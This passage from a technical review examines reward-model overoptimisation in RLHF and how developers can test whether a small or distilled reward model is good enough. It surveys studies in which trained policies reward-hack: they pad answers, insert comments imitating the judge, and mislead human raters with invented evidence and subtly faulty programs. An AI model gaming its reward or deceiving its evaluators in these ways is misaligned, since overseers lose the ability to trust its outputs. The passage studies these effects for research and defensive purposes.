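At a given KL, the penalty did raise the proxy score, so a penalised run had a larger proxy-gold gap than an unpenalised one. The penalised run would look better to a developer who saw only the proxy score. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

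If the finding holds generally, a good result under a strong penalty comes from the left side of the gold curve, where proxies of different sizes look alike. Measuring the gold curve would also take less training, because a developer could save checkpoints from one unpenalised run instead of training many policies at different values of λ.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO itself also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why. The equivalence might not hold with a different optimiser.

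Some restraints do more than stop training early. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of GRPO. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so an answer does the most harm when the proxy reward model puts it on the wrong side of that average. The method estimates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move an answer to the other side. It gives less weight to answers that a small change would move, and some of these get a negative weight.

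They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with a policy and a proxy of 1 billion parameters each. Under ordinary training, the policy's gold-judged win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end. Their method finished at 60.0%, higher than even perfectly timed early stopping would have achieved, so here the choice of method affected how well the policy could do with the same small proxy. The method did not replace the KL penalty, since the gold score still collapsed at λ = 0.001.

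### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To interpret α and β, Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart's law by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart happens because a high proxy score is partly luck. If the gold score is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. With the standard deviations from the earlier benign case, this is 0.8. Because the share is constant, regressional Goodhart alone can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues connect it with α, which falls short of the slope of the proxy score.

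*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation takes the policy outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly responsible for β and for the eventual fall in gold score. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as greater robustness to unfamiliar answers. If so, compression does most of its harm only after the policy has left the training data, which is consistent with the small differences at low KL.

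*Causal* Goodhart can look much like the regressional kind. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a proxy may learn to reward length, but padding an answer adds no information. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and caution that their formulas may break down for models strong enough to do it. Their experiments used GPT-3-era models, so this caution matters more now than in 2022.

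The classification is an interpretation of the curves, and the fits don't prove it. A peak in the gold score shows that independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation, but several kinds of error could produce a similar peak.

### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. It combines the two limits on the gold gain from the discussion of KL budgets, one set by the budget K and the other by the number of comparisons M. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

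√min(ln M, K)

The idea resembles picking the best of N draws from a normal distribution. That draw lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so each further gain requires multiplying N. A budget of K nats lets the policy select about as strictly as picking the best of e^K answers. Selecting that strictly is useful only if the preference data can identify the best answers, and M comparisons cover a limited number of answers.

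Their gold model was Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used a fixed 4-billion-parameter model to sample 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. As a second method, they reweighted the same answers by exp(r/λ), as in the formula for the optimal policy.

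The table shows how well different functions of M fitted these peaks for the 0.6-billion proxy with best-of-n sampling. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) is almost a straight-line function of ln M, so the two are hard to tell apart. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the difference in fit was not statistically significant, and ln M fitted slightly better when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The tests favoured √(ln M) for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies trained on clean labels.

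The practical conclusion is about the same under either function. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500. Under the square-root law, another 500-fold increase would add only 77% as much gain as the first. The number of prompts also grew, from two to 1,000, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts.

A developer can learn less from the experiment about the effect of compression. The appendix plots peak gold reward for all three proxy sizes but gives no values, and the statistical tests compare formulas within each size. The tests show that the same law fits every size, but not that a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy performs almost as well as a 4-billion-parameter one.

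Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. Both of their methods can only select from answers that the reference model has already written, which limits the KL divergence to about 8 nats for best-of-n and 9 for the reweighting. An exploit that the reference model produces once in 100,000 answers has only an 8% chance of appearing among the 8,192 answers to a prompt. Training a policy at λ = 0.1 could still raise that exploit to 18% of the policy's output if its reward were one point higher than that of other answers. The law therefore describes a proxy used to select answers, and the researchers list policy training as future work.

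### The teacher of a distilled model as gold standard

A developer who has distilled a reward model already has a gold model in the teacher, which labelled the data, and a proxy in the student. The remaining steps are to train a policy on the student, save checkpoints at rising KL, and score their answers with the teacher.

Let h be the reward that people would give an answer, g the teacher's score and r the student's, all on one scale. The student's full error is then

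r − h = (r − g) + (g − h)

Grading with the teacher measures only r − g. Suppose the student's average score rises by 3 points during training, while the teacher's rises by 2.4 and human ratings rise by 1.5. The developer sees a gap of 0.6 points, but the gap between the student's scores and human ratings is 1.5 points.

This limitation can be acceptable in a decision about compression. If the developer would otherwise train on the teacher, the teacher's differences from human preferences are a problem with or without the student, and the teacher's score shows the error that distillation has added. The developer can also train a second policy on the teacher to the same KL. That policy will score higher under the teacher, and the difference between the two policies' scores is the loss to compare with ε.

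The teacher's scores can still be too low or too high. If a student is too small to learn one of the teacher's biases, a policy trained against that student may give answers that people prefer but the teacher scores lower. If the student has copied the bias, the policy can exploit it while both models' scores rise.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how this can happen in a related setting, where a student language model learns from its own answers and a teacher's preferences supply the reward. With a teacher that preferred correct and shorter answers, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. With a teacher that preferred overlong, repetitive answers, the student learned that preference and concentrated on a narrow set of such answers. Checking the student against the second teacher's preferences would not have revealed the problem, because the two agreed.

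An example from Gao and colleagues shows how a gold model can disagree with people. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", the usual answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, the highest of the three. One riddle proves little about averages, but it illustrates how a gold curve can rise while the answers get worse.

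Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also mention that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to human preferences. Their gold model and all their proxies had the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy was half the gold model's size, so the models probably shared some errors.

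A teacher can also label new data quickly, which makes it possible to retrain the proxy during a run. Gao and colleagues consider dividing a run into k equal stages and retraining the proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across stages, the final gold score rises by β · d · ln k. For the small proxy at 50 nats, retraining once, halfway through, would raise the gold score from 0.16 to 2.61, which is higher than the large proxy's peak of 1.79 without retraining. The formula must fail when the stages become very short, and Gao and colleagues did not test its assumptions, so the result is a reason to try retraining but does not reliably predict the gain. Retraining with the teacher's labels also cannot correct the teacher's mistakes.

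### Choosing a gold model

For policies and proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, Ono and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, one of the best performers on RewardBench, as the gold model. For those of 2.8 and 3 billion, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, reasoning that the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy.

They then asked whether their conclusions depended on that choice. The table shows win rates against human-written summaries for 1-billion-parameter policies, trained by four methods and judged by up to three models. Gemma 3 comes from a different model family than the policies, the proxies and both gold models.

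| Training method | Skywork, 8B (gold) | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| Ensemble with a penalty on disagreement | 6.1% | not tested | 3.5% |
| AdvPO, an earlier method for uncertain rewards | 47.0% | not tested | 25.1% |
| Their method | 60.0% | 78.5% | 43.7% |

Every judge ranked the methods it saw in the same order, but win rates against human-written summaries depended on the judge. The best policy won more often than not when Skywork or GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge, and usually lost when Gemma was. A developer can therefore rely on a gold model more for choosing between two reward models than for deciding whether a policy is good enough.

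Ono and colleagues also chose each method's hyperparameters by its win rate under the gold model on the evaluation prompts. The Skywork figures are therefore somewhat inflated for all the methods, and the Gemma results are better evidence because Gemma was not used to choose the hyperparameters. A developer with two candidate gold models should use one for tuning and keep the other for the final comparison.

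Changing the gold model between sizes makes it harder to measure the effect of size. Ono and colleagues report that their 1-billion-parameter proxy started out about as accurate as their 2.8-billion-parameter one but lost accuracy much faster during training. Accuracy here means agreement with the gold model on the policy's current answers. The result fits Gao and colleagues' and seems to count against small reward models, but proxy size may explain only part of the difference. The smaller proxy was measured against Skywork and the larger one against GPT-4.1 Nano, and the policies and values of λ also differed.

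A gold model also has to judge well on the answers that training produces, which may look nothing like those it was tested on. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. In one setting, where the policy and a verdict-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge received only two stories at a time, so it could not detect that nearly all of them started the same way.

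Their gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies, which could have biased it toward policies trained on verdict-only judges. As a check, they had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained on the two kinds of judge. It chose the verdict-only side's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The advantage may be real but too small for 80 comparisons to detect, or it may exist mainly in the original gold judge's verdicts.

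Fine-tuned judges may fall back on their base model's preferences when scoring unfamiliar text, and Raychev and colleagues suggest a way to check for this. A researcher would compare the gold judge with its base model on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agree increasingly as training goes on, the gold judge may be relying less on what it learned from the preference data. Proxies from the same family could be drifting towards the same preferences, in which case their agreement with the gold judge would be weak evidence of the stories' quality.

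## Human judges, stronger judges and checkable tasks as the standard

Researchers usually choose a gold reward model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates a real situation in which human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture. But a gold model whose scores match human judgments before training may no longer match them on the trained policy's answers, so the developer has to check it on those too.

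In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found such a loss of agreement with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. On pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human writing, ROUGE agreed with human labelers about 57% of the time. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to chance, about 50%. A developer can test a gold reward model the same way by having people judge pairs of answers from several checkpoints. With 400 pairs per checkpoint, the standard error is about 2.5 points, just small enough to detect a drop of about 7 points.

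### Human preference as training continues

Stiennon and colleagues also gave an early demonstration of overoptimisation with people as the gold standard. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts against one reward model, using a range of KL coefficients, and one policy reached a KL divergence of about 250. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

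This result matters because it doesn't depend on a synthetic gold model. However, it provides little evidence about compression, because the policy and the reward model were the same size and the reward model was an early version that the researchers later replaced.

Their separate accuracy measurements are more useful on that point. Across reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, a developer who halved the reward model's size would need about three times as many comparisons to recover the lost accuracy, and the extra data might not recover the lost robustness.

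Human judges can expose some errors that a reward model makes and they don't. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained on that model could gain reward by adding length that readers don't want. But length appears to influence people too, since their preference for the policy's summaries over those by the original authors fell by about 5 points, to around 65%, once the researchers controlled for it. Raters should therefore compare answers of similar length, or the developer should adjust for length afterwards.

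### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose raters compare a policy trained on a small reward model with one trained on a larger model to the same KL divergence. To distinguish a win rate of p from 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance test, the developer needs about

n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons. For p = 0.53, this comes to about 2,200. A win rate of 55% needs about 780 and one of 60% about 190, so a test with a few hundred comparisons can detect only a large difference.

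The required sample grows if the three-point advantage refers to which answer is really better, because raters make mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If every pair has a better answer and raters err independently and equally often, 73% agreement means each rater is right about 84% of the time. A true win rate of 53% then appears as 52%, and the required sample rises to about 4,700.

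Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the small reward model is sufficient. With 200 comparisons, a 50% win rate has a 95% interval from 43% to 57%, which is wide enough to include a serious loss. If the acceptable loss is three points, the whole interval has to lie above 47%. When the two policies are equally good, an 80% chance of that result requires about 2,200 comparisons. Accounting for differences between training runs requires additional runs.

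The win rate may not reveal a rare exploit, even over 2,200 comparisons. If the policies are otherwise equal, an exploit in 1.5% of answers can lower the win rate by at most 0.75 percentage points. But it would appear about 33 times in the sample, so raters who flag strange or harmful answers could still find it.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Human raters are a weaker standard when the policy's mistakes are hard to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known answers. One policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could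 run their own tests.

Correctness barely changed after RLHF, but the raters approved more answers. The table also shows the raters' false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they accepted) on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
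| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The trained policy's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

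In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The figures in the table may still show how raters responded to these policies, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such policies.

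Better-informed raters should catch more of these mistakes. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, and the programming benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, whereas raters wrote only a few. Raters with time to search the passage can spot an invented quotation, and a full set of tests exposes a program that handles only simple cases. But Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill or give the same raters more time, so their study doesn't show how much skill or time would help. Careful labels at the start of training may not be enough, since the task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people with no time limit and false positives still rose by 24 points.

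In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policies for being correct. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This supports their explanation that the policies learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward. However, the objection to their code applies to the wider set-up.

The small reward model learned from people's choices, so it can overrate confident claims, apparent evidence and length, as they do. Human approval is therefore good evidence that a policy isn't producing gibberish or using other exploits that no reader would accept, but much weaker evidence that it isn't making plausible errors. A developer can measure the problem by including prompts with known answers and comparing the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, before and after training. Suppose half of the policy's answers are right both before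 and after training, and raters accept 70% of the right ones each time. If the false positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, approval rises by 12 points even though accuracy hasn't changed.

The result favours the small reward model if raters with enough time and evidence find that its policy falls short of the larger model's by no more than the acceptable loss. If hurried raters prefer the small model's policy but careful raters do not, the developer should trust the careful raters.

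### Panels of stronger models

Careful human judgement is slow, so developers often use stronger language models instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check a cheaper model that supplied the reward. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The cheaper model, called the training verifier, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

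They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. The experiment compares a weak verifier with a more accurate one, not two sizes of the same model.

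Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked for criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

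Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the weak verifier's new credits were no more trustworthy. The share of rejected credits again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The share of false credits can rise without the policy exploiting more errors, because genuine improvement can slow while the number of false credits stays the same. But the other measurements make reward hacking the better explanation. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the medical policy's panel score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then fell to 0.360, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at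 0.316.

The panel also needs checking against people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on criteria that the experts passed and on those they failed. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. So when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits, the panel may be wrong in some of those cases. The experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the panel judges answers from a policy trained to satisfy a rubric.

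The two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, made similar kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 53,447 cases that the panel rejected, the verifier had given full credit for part of a compound criterion (36.0%), treated something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%), or accepted a loosely related statement (29.4%). A larger judge can therefore be much more accurate and still have the same kinds of weakness.

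Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure for developers who can't afford a panel at every checkpoint. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in the prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The measure could help developers decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric.

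### Faults in the rubric

A panel that uses the same rubric as the training verifier will miss whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the same three models compare answers without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

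The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded included content, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. Answers nearly tripled in length. The researchers present the link to rubric weighting as a correlation and did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. The size of the reversal probably also depends on the judges' instructions, because the supposedly rubric-free prompt told them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. On HealthBench questions, the overall loss was only 0.24 points.

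Small reward models trained on preference pairs have no rubric, but they can still miss the same flaws as a judge. If both the preference labels and the panel's instructions favour thoroughness, the panel will endorse the padding that the policy learned from the reward model. The developer should therefore word the panel's question in more than one way, including a plain request to choose the better answer.

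Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a measure that also works without a rubric. They select answers that earned a higher proxy reward than the starting model's answers to the same prompts, then use a stronger judge to measure what share of them are reward hacking. If that share is higher than the share among all answers, the reward gains are concentrated among bad answers.

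Yao and colleagues trained policies of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images, with hand-written rules as the reward. Under a rule that scored mainly format and favoured refusal, reward hacking fell from 42.6% of answers at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But a 235-billion-parameter judge rated the largest policy's answers below those of its starting model in 54.9% of comparisons. The judge came from the same Qwen3-VL family as the policies, so it could share some of their mistakes, and Yao and colleagues call it "not a perfect ground truth".

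The small reward model passes this kind of test if the panel's preference for the policy keeps growing with the proxy score and holds when the instructions change. A panel score that levels off while the proxy score rises is evidence against the model, especially if people agree with the panel on a sample of the disputed answers.

### Tasks with known answers

An answer key removes most of the shared errors, because persuasive wording cannot change the right answer to a mathematics problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used an answer key to measure how a policy exploits a weaker judge. The policy was a model of Gemini 2.5 Flash's class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge read each solution and gave eight separate verdicts, "right" or "wrong", on the final answer, and the reward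 was the share of "right" verdicts. The researchers used the answer key only to check the results, not in training.

The reward from the judge kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which Kenton and colleagues measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness. It is more informative here than the judge's accuracy. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts a random 95% of all answers is correct 72.5% of the time, but its coefficient is zero.

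The policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or another reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the policy also acted as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received one minus the solver's reward. The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer than without debate, and accuracy remained near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained directly on the answer key.

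The difference in peaks is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled three ordinary runs and four debate runs with different settings. They also treated several answers to the same question as independent, which they acknowledge makes their statistics overconfident. Distinguishing 72.6% from 74.7% with 80% power would take about 6,800 independent answers from each policy. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on training the solver, so some of their apparent stability over time may come from slower optimisation.

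Kenton and colleagues came close to testing a compressed judge when they kept the same judge model but removed its chain of thought and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Under ordinary training, this weaker judge was exploited faster than the standard one. With one critique it was still much less robust than the standard judge, but adding a rebuttal by the solver raised accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge reached with one critique. Whether a weak judge is adequate can therefore depend on the training procedure.

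Debate didn't remove the judge's weaknesses. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every exchange by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 50 to 150 words. The policy also exploited the judge even faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one solution at a time.

### From checkable to open-ended answers

Some of these failures, such as imitating a reviewer or writing with unearned authority, don't depend on the subject and could easily occur outside mathematics. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's errors may work on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a proxy score that rises on new prompts is weak evidence of real improvement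 in open-ended tasks too.

The rate of exploitation and the benefit of debate are much harder to generalize to tasks without checkable answers. Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it could often check a solution independently, but it has no comparable way to check whether a condolence letter is tactful. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist when no objective answer exists.

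Even in mathematics, an answer key checks only the final answer, so a policy that reaches it through bad reasoning still counts as correct. The program that compares answers can also make mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a trained verifier accepted a lone "{". Still, a simple comparison with a reliable key shares few errors with a reward model trained on preferences.

A developer can apply this standard to a small reward model by adding problems with known answers to the training prompts and hiding the answers from the reward model. If reward rises while accuracy falls, the reward model is inadequate for those problems at that KL budget. If accuracy rises as much as it does with a larger reward model, the small one passes for that kind of problem. Passing doesn't show that the model is adequate for judging tone, relevance or advice, where it may reward different mistakes.

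## Varying the KL penalty and the reward model's size together

An answer key can show whether a trained policy is good, but not whether it would have stayed good under a weaker KL penalty. The most direct way to find out is to train again with a weaker penalty and check the result. The developer should do the same with a larger reward model, because some of the damage from weakening the penalty might occur with a reward model of any size.

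### The crossed design

The developer trains two or more reward models of different sizes on the same preference pairs, using base models from one family. The developer then trains the same starting policy against each reward model, on the same prompts, at several values of λ, such as 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0. Every run continues well past the usual stopping point, with checkpoints saved throughout. The developer scores the checkpoints with a gold standard that had no part in the training, and plots the scores against KL divergence from the original reference policy.

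The runs at λ = 0 matter most, because they have no KL penalty to keep the policy away from the reward model's errors. The other runs show whether the penalty does anything besides limit how far the policy moves.

The optimal policy depends only on r/λ. The developer should therefore divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the reference policy's answers before training, so that a given λ restrains both policies equally.

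Repeating the runs with new seeds is essential, and each repeat should include training the reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran their whole pipeline three times for a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. With a KL penalty, the policy's win rate against reference answers was 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. The method they were testing beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points in the same repeats. The win rate's standard deviation across repeats was about 7 points, but that of the difference between methods was only 0.9. A developer comparing reward-model sizes can likewise get a less noisy comparison by giving both sizes the same starting policy and preference data in each repeat.

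Long runs also reduce the number of seeds needed. In the earlier example of two gold curves, the small and large proxies differed by 0.14 at 4 nats and by 1.38 at 50 nats. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, then with three seeds per size the standard error of the difference is 0.16. The gap at 4 nats is smaller than that, while the gap at 50 nats is more than eight times as large. Detecting the gap at 4 nats, at two standard errors, would take 17 seeds per size.

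### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | The small model is sufficient up to the largest budget tested | The small model has errors the policy reaches only at higher KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at low KL | About the same for both sizes | About the same for both sizes |
| Gold score at high KL | Still the same, within the accepted loss ε | Lower with the small model, whose curve levels off or falls first |
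| Effect of lowering λ | Similar for both sizes | Worse with the small model |
| Proxy-gold gap | Grows at the same rate for both | Grows faster with the small model once the curves part |
| Repeats with new seeds | The curves coincide again | The curves part again, at a similar KL |

Both explanations predict the same result at low KL, so one successful run under a strong penalty can't show which is right. The effect of lowering λ is the most useful single number. In the example of two gold curves, lowering λ enough to move both policies from 4 nats to 50 would reduce the gold score of the policy trained with the small model by 1.24 points relative to the policy trained with the large one.

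Two other results are possible. If the curves differ from the start, the small reward model is worse even at low KL, and the developer can reject it without looking for hidden errors. If both curves fall together, the small model is sufficient by definition, but only because the larger one fails too. The developer then needs better preference data or a different kind of reward model more than a bigger one.

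### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

*Nemotron-Cascade* contains one of the few published comparisons of reward-model sizes in which the policy stays the same. Its developers trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, the smallest scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2%. They then used each one to train Nvidia's reasoning model AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. They report using their final recipe, which sets λ to zero, in every run.

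The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard with style control, an adjustment meant to separate an answer's substance from its length and formatting. The score of the policy trained with the 7-billion model depended heavily on whether this adjustment was applied. That policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion model. *Nemotron-Cascade* interprets this as reward hacking, and the evidence together is persuasive because style control is meant to discount length.

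The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. If that means percentage points, the difference is about one problem. Coding results differed by less than 1%. The small reward model therefore hurt some results more than others, and a developer who tested only coding would have missed the harm.

The developers also report how long training stayed useful. In the next table, sequence-level loss means averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, which stops long answers from dominating. Reward shaping standardises the rewards within each group of answers and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1.

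| Reward model and policy | λ | Other settings | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AceReason 7B | 0.001 | Token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B, AceReason 7B | 0.001 | Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B, AceReason 7B | 0.001 | Sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
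| 72B, unified 8B | 0.001 | Sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B, unified 8B | 0 | Token-level loss | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

*Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that small reward models give noisier rewards and that training with them requires a KL penalty and other stabilising measures, while training with large ones does not. If this is correct, it matches the pattern in the right-hand column of the prediction table.

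All three runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model used λ = 0.001, so the improvement from step 350 to step 950 came from the loss and the reward shaping, not from the penalty. The developers say that adding a KL term helps when training collapses early, but they give no figures. The two runs with the 72-billion-parameter model differ in λ, the loss and the shaping, so the effects of these three changes could have offset one another.

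The range of λ is also very narrow. A coefficient of 0.001, which Bai and colleagues used too, barely constrains the policy, so removing it might make little difference whatever the reward model's size.

The step numbers also don't show which runs were more stable, because they mark the best checkpoint before collapse. The collapse came later, at a step the developers do not give. The 7-billion-parameter model's best checkpoint in its final configuration was at step 950, later than in either run with the 72-billion-parameter model.

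### The missing runs

The size comparison and the stability tests together cover only part of a grid.

| Policy and λ | 7B reward model | 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| AceReason 7B, λ = 0 | Benchmark scores only | Benchmark scores only |
| AceReason 7B, λ = 0.001 | Best checkpoints at steps 350, 550 and 950 | Missing |
| Unified 8B, λ = 0 | Missing | Best checkpoint at step 600 |
| Unified 8B, λ = 0.001 | Missing | Best checkpoint at step 500 |

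The most informative additional run would train the AceReason policy against the 72-billion-parameter reward model, with λ = 0.001 and token-level loss. If that run also collapsed soon after step 350, the small reward model would not be the cause. If it stayed stable beyond step 950, reward-model size would become the likelier cause. Training the unified 8B policy against the 7-billion-parameter reward model would test the same question by showing whether the AceReason policy was unusually prone to collapse.

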